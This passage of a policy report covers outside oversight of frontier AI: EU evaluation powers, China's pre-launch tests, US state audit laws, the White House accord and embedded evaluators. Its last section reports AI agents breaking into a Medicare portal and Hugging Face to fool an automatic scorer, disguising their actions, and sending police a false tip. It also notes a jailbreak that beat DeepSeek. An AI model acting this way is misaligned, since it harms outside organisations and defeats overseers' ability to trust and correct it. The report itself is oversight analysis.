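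Political will may be harder to find than staff. An EU official told AFP anonymously that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American companies, because Europe depends on their technology. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has since sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but a request does a company far less harm than a fine or a ban. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has also said openly that the Commission can "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

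In an open letter in November, several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament called on the Commission to move faster, following up its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, using fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. A first evaluation would give the Commission an independent check on those declarations and show other developers what to expect.

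### Keeping a model out of Europe

A developer comes under these rules when it places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The Act exempts research, testing and development before that point. A developer can therefore postpone the Commission's scrutiny by launching later in Europe than elsewhere, though it loses European sales in the meantime.

A company can avoid outside testing more effectively by withholding a model from Europe altogether. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, neither ENISA nor AISI got access. A company can also use its best model internally for months, to write software or train successors, before anyone in Europe can buy it. On a strict reading of the exemption, the Commission can't demand access until the model is on the European market.

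The Commission rejects that reading in some cases. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped from its test environment and affected the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports more broadly that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Some lawyers doubt that the rules would cover even an escaped model that affected the EU market, and four members of the European Parliament have complained that the exemption leaves Europeans "unprotected".

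The wording of the Act gives the Commission some support, because the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and an AI agent that attacks another company's servers is clearly operating outside the laboratory. But lawmakers wrote that phrase with planned trials in mind, and an escape is unplanned. The Commission could more safely argue that a developer whose models are on sale in Europe failed to assess their risks properly. Bloomberg's sources suggested something similar. This argument would not help with a model that the company never sells in Europe.

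The Commission may have more power over special editions such as Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5. If Fable is on the European market, the Commission could argue that Article 92 covers the underlying model and entitles it to a copy without Fable's filters. This route would have been quicker than months of negotiation over Mythos. The Commission has not tested the argument in public, and an American export control could still block delivery, as it could under a British statute. The official who spoke to AFP admitted that Europe could face similar delays with future models.

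### China's approval before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, cover services that offer AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Before launch, a service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with officials, who interpret that phrase broadly enough to include most public chatbots. The measures exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in China.

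The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the approval process. The developer first assesses its own service or hires another firm to do it. It then sends a report of the assessment to the CAC's provincial office, along with information about its training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Provincial officials review the documents and try out the service, and the national office makes the final decision. A company that builds an app on an approved model can usually complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

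The need for approval can delay the release of a finished product. Baidu, the Chinese search company, presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only on 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval.

Officials can also question a company after launch. The company must explain where its training data came from, how people labelled it and how the algorithm works, and must provide technical help. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have it blocked.

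### The published pass marks

A technical committee on cybersecurity standards published detailed requirements in February 2024, under the name TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced them in November 2025 and largely kept the same approach. The 2024 document sets these minimum samples and pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| People check the training data | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
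| Software checks the training data | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model answers questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| The model receives questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model receives questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The last test stops developers from passing by making their models refuse anything sensitive. Its questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, and the model has to give acceptable answers. The 90% mark is fairly lenient, since a model can give 100 bad answers in 1,000 and still pass. Developers choose their own questions within these rules, so a high score may be partly due to easy questions. Officials also run their own trials as a check, but the CAC does not publish the results.

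The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. It publishes the names of approved services, but not their scores or the names of rejected applicants.

### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese requirements list 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes calls to overthrow the state as well as terrorism, violence and pornography. The others cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive fields such as medicine. Almost all the tests check whether an answer is acceptable. They do not measure how well the model could attack a computer network or guide someone through making a biological weapon.

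The 2024 document's introduction advises developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. But the document sets no test or pass mark for any of these dangers. A model could therefore be excellent at hacking and still win approval, as long as its answers stayed within the content rules. A voluntary framework that the same committee published in 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons in more depth.

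CAISI reported in 2025 that a common jailbreak defeated even DeepSeek's most secure model almost every time. This shows that a developer can operate under China's rules and still release a model with weak defences against misuse. It is imperfect evidence about the Chinese system, because CAISI tested downloaded weights and not the public service, which may have extra filters.

### How the two systems differ

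Chinese officials see a service before the public does and can refuse to let it launch, whereas the Commission does not approve models in advance. A developer that has signed the Code sends the AI Office a report on its model around the time of release, but does not have to wait for an answer. By the time the Commission opens an evaluation, millions of people may already be using the model. European customers therefore get new products sooner, but bear more of the risk of a fault that only an outside test would have found.

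European law lets the Commission demand a model's weights and everything the developer's staff can see. The published Chinese tests are much shallower, relying on samples of training data and the model's answers. China has tested hundreds of services this way, however, while the Commission has not completed an evaluation. A Chinese regulator could probably obtain more than the published rules require, because few companies would refuse, but how often that happens is not public.

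In Europe, rival developers have broadly the same duties if their models pass the systemic-risk threshold, whether they are American, Chinese or European. The main exception is for models on the market before 2 August 2025, whose developers have until August 2027 to comply. Companies that signed the Code have also made a clearer promise about outside evaluators than Meta, which did not sign.

China's rule applies to every company that serves the Chinese public, but OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services there. The rule therefore delays Chinese developers in their home market without giving American ones an advantage there. A Chinese developer can publish its weights abroad for anyone to download, since that is not in itself a public service in China. If it also sells a powerful model in Europe, it has to satisfy the European Commission separately, because neither the EU nor China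 accepts the other's assessment.

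## Private auditors in state laws and in the White House accord

A government without enough testers of its own can require developers to hire outside ones. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require yearly outside audits of frontier developers. From 2028 a large developer must pay a private auditor to check its safety practices, and must publish the auditor's report. The state needs few technical staff for this, unlike the European Commission's AI Office, but it has to trust an auditor that the developer chose and can replace.

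### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Illinois's law closely follows the definitions and thresholds of two earlier laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including revenue from affiliated companies.

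A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it measures and limits catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. When it releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
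|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's legislature originally passed the RAISE Act with an audit requirement. The requirement was dropped during months of negotiations in which industry had heavy influence, according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

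Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI asked California's governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Both companies expressed support for the RAISE Act when New York's governor signed it, but said they would prefer a national law.

### What Illinois requires

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

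The version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the Illinois General Assembly passed lets a developer choose its auditor. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, a phrase the act does not define. The developer pays the auditor but cannot make the fee depend on the result. An auditor may still soften its findings in the hope of winning next year's contract. The act does not limit how many years an auditor can serve, and a developer can replace one that wrote a harsh report.

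The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. To protect its secrets, the developer can restrict copying and note-taking and make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises. The act does not expressly entitle the auditor to run the model, test a reduced-safeguard version or interview employees in private.

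The audit mainly checks whether the developer followed its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model on questions about biological weapons and not to release one that scores above 20%. The auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and obeyed the limit, but does not have to decide whether the questions were hard enough or whether 20% was safe. The developer could raise the limit to 40%, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor can recommend improvements to the developer's procedures, but the developer does not have to adopt them.

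The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls, and disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Even on request, the attorney general is entitled under the act only to a redacted version.

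Under the act, only the attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit, failing to publish the report or breaking its own framework. Although a private firm does the inspecting, this is adversarial access as defined earlier, because the developer can be penalized for refusing and the state can use the findings against it.

The maximum penalty for a first violation is only $1 million, or about 11 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its sales in the second quarter of 2026. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act equals about 11 days of revenue at the same rate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at their second assurance level would cost at least $1 million, so for a first violation, a developer could pay less to skip a thorough audit than to have one. But it would also have to explain publicly why it had skipped an audit that its competitors had undergone, which might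 worry it more than the fine.

The Illinois audit doesn't fit neatly into any of Brundage and colleagues' four levels. It covers the whole company's procedures, while a lowest-level audit examines only part of them, but it does not guarantee the hands-on model testing that even a lowest-level audit includes. It also takes place only once a year, so a developer that releases a model every six months could launch and replace one between audits.

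### Support from the leading developers

OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported SB 315. Cesar Fernandez, an Anthropic official, told WIRED that the bill would help set a baseline "that every leading AI developer is expected to meet" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*). The bill was also in both companies' commercial interest. They already published frameworks and worked with outside evaluators, so it would raise costs more for rivals that did less.

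Google, xAI and Meta did not immediately reply to questions about their positions on the Illinois bill, according to a news report quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. But Chamber of Progress, a trade group that lists Google and Amazon among its partners, urged lawmakers to reject the bill, arguing that it would expose companies' sensitive systems.

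Other trade groups argued that the audits were not yet possible. NetChoice (2026) told a House committee that the bill relied on "nonexistent infrastructure" and that the auditing profession could not meet the 2028 deadline. CCIA (2026), which represents technology and communications firms, raised similar concerns when it asked for a veto. The act requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for testing whether a frontier model is dangerous.

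The objection is weaker against the audit Illinois requires. Auditors in finance and computer security routinely check whether a company followed its written procedures, and much of the Illinois audit is the same kind of work. A more serious problem is that too few people understand both auditing and frontier models. Guaranteed demand for audits from 2028 gives firms a reason to train more of them, but the first audits may be shallow.

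### California's auditors without a duty to audit

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two acts to regulate private AI auditors. CIO Dive describes them as a framework for independent evaluations and audits. Neither act requires a developer to hire an auditor.

AB 1405 creates a public register. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The rule covers all kinds of AI systems, not just frontier models. The audited company may choose and pay the auditor. An auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the subject being audited.

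The report goes to the audited company, which does not have to publish it. The report must list any gaps in the auditor's access, a useful requirement that the Illinois act does not state explicitly. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their profession's existing rules, which gives large accounting firms an early advantage.

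SB 813 adds a higher status, the "independent verification organization". By 1 January 2028 a state agency must write criteria for auditors who want to show expertise in measuring AI risks. These organisations may charge market rates to the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the findings. Each must report to the legislature every year on its methods and funding, but not on what it found at any company.

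The legislature removed most of what might have persuaded a developer to volunteer for an audit. An early version of the bill would have given companies a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by a certified model. A later version replaced this with a presumption, which a plaintiff could rebut, that the company had taken reasonable care. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that under the final act, an audit that meets a state-recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit. A developer might still want an audit to reassure customers or insurers.

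Business and campaign groups, rather than frontier developers, made the main public arguments. According to Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce strongly opposed an earlier draft of AB 1405 because auditors had no objective standards to apply. The Transparency Coalition supported the bill, comparing AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) names Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, as the source of SB 813.

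California's register would be more useful if the state also required audits, and Illinois's audits would be more trustworthy with a similar check on auditors. The Illinois audits start a year before California's register opens, so the first frontier auditors will work without it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

All these laws let the audited company choose and pay its auditor. The best experimental evidence on whether that distorts the findings comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the regulator at 473 factories.

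The researchers randomly placed 233 factories in a new system and left the rest under the old one. Factories in the new system could not choose their auditors, who were assigned at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated some of the measurements without telling the auditors in advance which ones they would check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were more accurate.

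Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59%. Reported readings clustered just below the legal limit, a sign that auditors were making them up. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the improvement came from the incentives rather than from the honesty of particular firms.

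The factories also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. Accurate audits led factories to pollute less, probably because the regulator could punish serious offenders.

Illinois has adopted none of the three main changes. It bans linking auditors' fees to results, which stops the crudest form of pressure, but auditors in Gujarat could tell what a factory wanted without a contract that tied their fees to the results. Illinois could adopt central payment fairly easily, because its act already makes large developers share the state's costs of running the law, and legislators could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

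Random assignment would be harder. Gujarat had many auditors who could do the same routine job, whereas only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer. Some of those organisations may have recently worked for the developer, and an auditor assigned at random would need months to learn how the company operates. A state could instead choose from a short list after excluding firms with conflicts.

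Repeating an AI auditor's work would be harder than repeating a pollution measurement, for which an engineer can put a second probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An auditor's judgment that a company's controls are adequate can't be checked against a single number, and two honest auditors might disagree. A second team could repeat a sample of model tests or reread a sample of documents. This would catch an auditor who had done no real work, but not necessarily one who had judged the company generously.

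The experiment also changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much each change contributed. Auditors of well-known AI companies may also have more to lose from a scandal than little-known pollution auditors did. The 80% figure is therefore no guide to how much similar rules would improve AI audits. The experiment is still strong evidence that when companies choose and pay their auditors, the findings can be badly wrong without anyone outside noticing.

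### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Commerce Department, did not sign. The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

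The one-page text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of checks:

1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including any attempt to hack outside systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that carries out its own assessment.
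4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord sets no criteria for independence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. It also does not specify what the auditor may see. The auditor's report goes to the board committee, with no promise that the government or the public will receive it. The accord provides no penalty for a company that ignores a finding.

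The board committee could still give the fourth layer some force, even without a new law. Directors who receive a written warning about a dangerous flaw can't later claim ignorance, and shareholders might sue them if they do nothing. But directors have a duty to protect the company, which may include keeping an embarrassing finding quiet, so the committee is a poor substitute for a reader whose job is to protect the public.

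The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Trump, however, emphasized self-policing, telling reporters, "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

A developer could not use the accord to avoid the Illinois audit. The Illinois act accepts compliance with federal rules or guidance only if they require incident reports and audits at least as strict as the state's. The accord has no system for reporting incidents.

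### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Earlier that month, Anthropic had promised to host "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company, and OpenAI had promised something similar. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in a September essay. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and ask employees about it, whereas an ordinary evaluator usually sees only a version that is nearly ready for release.

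Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Accenture would not meet. Whether Accenture could serve as Anthropic's auditor under the Illinois act depends on what "financial interest" means.

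On 15 October Anthropic announced a more independent arrangement with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams to internal systems. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

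Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | Who controls publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Material for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can dispute in public | None named |
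| Third | Roughly what an employee sees | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio had published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and was now reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was also talking to other possible evaluators, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

METR's arrangement is the best-documented step any signatory took that autumn towards the accord's third layer. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before signing, so the accord probably did little to bring the arrangement about. METR had also investigated a security incident at OpenAI that summer, but the October reports describe no comparable standing access there.

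### Limits that the companies set

Critics object that the companies can choose their evaluators, restrict what those evaluators see and end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR called on developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose what evaluators could not see.

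Anthropic's terms address part of this criticism. The company gave up any veto over METR's findings and kept only the right to remove narrowly defined kinds of information. METR can say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the removed information, so an unreasonable redaction could embarrass Anthropic. This improves on the contracts that Brundage and colleagues described. Anthropic also acknowledged that the standards for access, reporting and funding were not settled.

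The public dispute mechanism does not help if Anthropic ends the arrangement. Anthropic compared METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR could publicly object to being removed, and Anthropic's reputation would probably suffer, though the consequences would be milder than those a bank would face for locking out its regulator.

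The size of the team is another limit. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security specialist Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. The team's small size is a good reason not to treat a clean report from METR as proof that the whole company is safe, but six people with good access can still find flaws that a larger outside team would miss.

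Under Brundage and colleagues' scheme, METR's access to Anthropic lasts longer and goes deeper than a typical audit at the lowest level. It falls well short of the highest level because METR works with the systems and records Anthropic provides, and so still depends largely on the company's honesty.

### One auditor for several rivals

With so few qualified evaluators, the same organisation will often examine competing developers. An organisation that has examined several can recognise when one has unusually weak controls. But its staff may also reveal one developer's secrets to another, if only through the questions they ask.

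Anthropic reduced this risk by withholding its model architecture from METR. But commercially sensitive information can also be relevant to a model's dangers. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that this overlap had led to disputes and redactions. For example, an evaluator who suspects that a design change has made a model's reasoning harder to monitor may need to see the architecture that Anthropic withholds.

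An evaluator can instead assign separate teams to competing clients and let the teams share only general methods. Large accounting firms audit rival banks this way. A small non-profit may not have enough specialists for two separate teams, and its managers would still oversee both.

The state laws do little about leaks. Illinois lets a developer impose confidentiality terms on an auditor but does not stop the auditor from working for the developer's rivals. An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 prohibited auditors from disclosing confidential information in most circumstances. The final act dropped that rule, so clients must rely on contracts, general trade secret law and, for accountants, professional codes. The draft would also have made auditors wait 12 months before taking a job with a company they had audited. Under the final act, an individual auditor cannot seek such a job during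 the audit but can accept one the day after it ends. The act also sets no waiting period for auditors who take their knowledge of the company to a competitor.

### Joint standards and competition law

Common standards would let an auditor ask every developer for the same evidence, and would make the results easier to compare. The accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to develop such standards. California's SB 813 requires the state to set up working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies.

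Such meetings raise legal risks. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually allow competitors to write technical standards together because the standards benefit buyers, but judges look closely at whether the participants used a standard to exclude a rival. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a maker of steel electrical conduit. The company and its allies had packed a standards association's meeting with new members, who voted to keep a competitor's plastic product out of an influential safety code.

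Leading developers could face a similar accusation if they wrote an audit standard that only companies of their size could afford. They could reduce the risk by inviting smaller developers and independent experts to help write it, and by publishing their reasons. An agreement on how to test a model or log an incident should then be fairly safe. An agreement to delay new models until everyone had finished testing would be much riskier, even if the companies were sincerely motivated by safety, because it would limit what customers could buy. Companies should also avoid discussing prices and release dates when they meet.

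Trump's signature on the accord does not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge and approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal, because only Congress could grant an exemption. A 2004 federal law reduces the antitrust damages that a standards organisation may have to pay if its process is open and balanced, but the law does not protect the companies that take part.

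California's working groups are less exposed to federal competition law because their engineers advise a state agency, which decides what to adopt and must report the groups' findings to the legislature. That law generally permits a state's own regulatory decisions, provided the state supervises any private companies involved. A developer that wants a common audit standard would therefore take less legal risk by proposing it to the agency than by agreeing on it privately with its competitors.

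## Investigations after AI agents broke into outside systems

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task with little supervision. After an agent breaks into another organisation's computers, its developer no longer holds all the evidence, because the victim has records too. Legislators and regulators also have a particular event to ask about.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. In July, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. By October, OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That month, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip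 about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Government testing can also cause harm. That summer, agents in AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people.

### The review that OpenAI invited

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let METR, the non-profit that later placed staff inside Anthropic, examine the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they returned twice in August and spent six days there in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

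OpenAI first gave the reviewers about 285 transcripts of agents at work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers noted in a draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a broader set. The reviewers ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' full chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

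OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and to seven agreed questions. The reviewers could not examine the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The review also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

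OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published text, apart from the general terms of the review. It allowed the published version to include 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts mattered, and stated that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the 91-page review came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account.

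METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given a task that was impossible because of a mistake in the test. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had described the attack the month before as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task. About 7% of the transcripts contained actions the agents had disguised, all on a small scale.

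The three reviewers had far more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had lied. The size of the message board is easy to check against the records, but the account of the agents' motives depends more on the model's summaries.

METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders had affected its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. They wanted developers to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after American plane crashes, and suggested a law if developers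 refused.

### Australia's inquiry into the Medicare breach

Australian officials depended on OpenAI to tell them about the breach, but could then check what the company said against their own server logs. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents a minister tabled in parliament.

| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent breaks into the Medicare portal |
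| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, notices the email |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

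Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September. The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Albanese set up a task force to review the incident and consider whether anyone had committed a crime, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

On 6 October a parliamentary committee holding a general inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Australian committees can usually summon witnesses and documents and hear confidential evidence in private, but they have little power to compel an executive who stays in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*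 (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had delayed because it "wanted to understand more of the facts". He agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent the email.

The tabled documents, almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released on 23 November at a senator's request, reveal more about the government than about OpenAI. They show that Services Australia classed the incident as low impact and that the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might go public first. The agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement, so OpenAI was not solely responsible for the delay in informing the Australian public.

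### Demands from the Senate and the FTC

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, wrote to Altman on 9 September. He asked 16 questions and wanted answers and internal records by 1 October, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He drew on METR's findings but complained that the reviewers could not query the main model and that OpenAI had redacted important details. He also alleged that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and let the tests continue. METR's review did not cover when the company found out, so it could not settle that allegation, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026).

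Hawley's letter was a request, and OpenAI faced no legal penalty for ignoring it. But a witness who defied a Senate subpoena could be prosecuted for contempt. Companies' secrets have less protection in Congress than in most agencies, because the Constitution shields members from lawsuits over what they reveal in official proceedings. Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI responded to both senators by pointing to its published account, according to Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). By early December there was no public record of a subpoena, a hearing or a fuller reply to Hawley.

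Hawley is due to lose his chairmanship when Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027, the date given in Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026). Maggie Hassan, who will chair the full Homeland Security Committee, plans an early hearing on AI risks. She already has evidence from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. At her request, it covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, which required no permission from their developers. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reports that each produced a plan for a terrorist attack in under 12 hours. These were black-box tests of products already on sale, so they could not have uncovered an incident involving an internal model.

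The FTC has used stronger powers. On 30 September it confirmed that it had been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies since the summer. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covers METR. In mid-October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, for records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. Each demand was about 50 pages long. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). It sent similar demands to individuals at other companies but did not name them.

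A company can ask the FTC to narrow or cancel such a demand, although its petition normally becomes public. If the company still refuses, the FTC can ask a federal court to order compliance. The FTC Act exempts the material the company hands over from freedom of information requests and restricts who may see it. But the FTC can share it with other law enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, must give it to congressional committees entitled to it, and can use it in a lawsuit.

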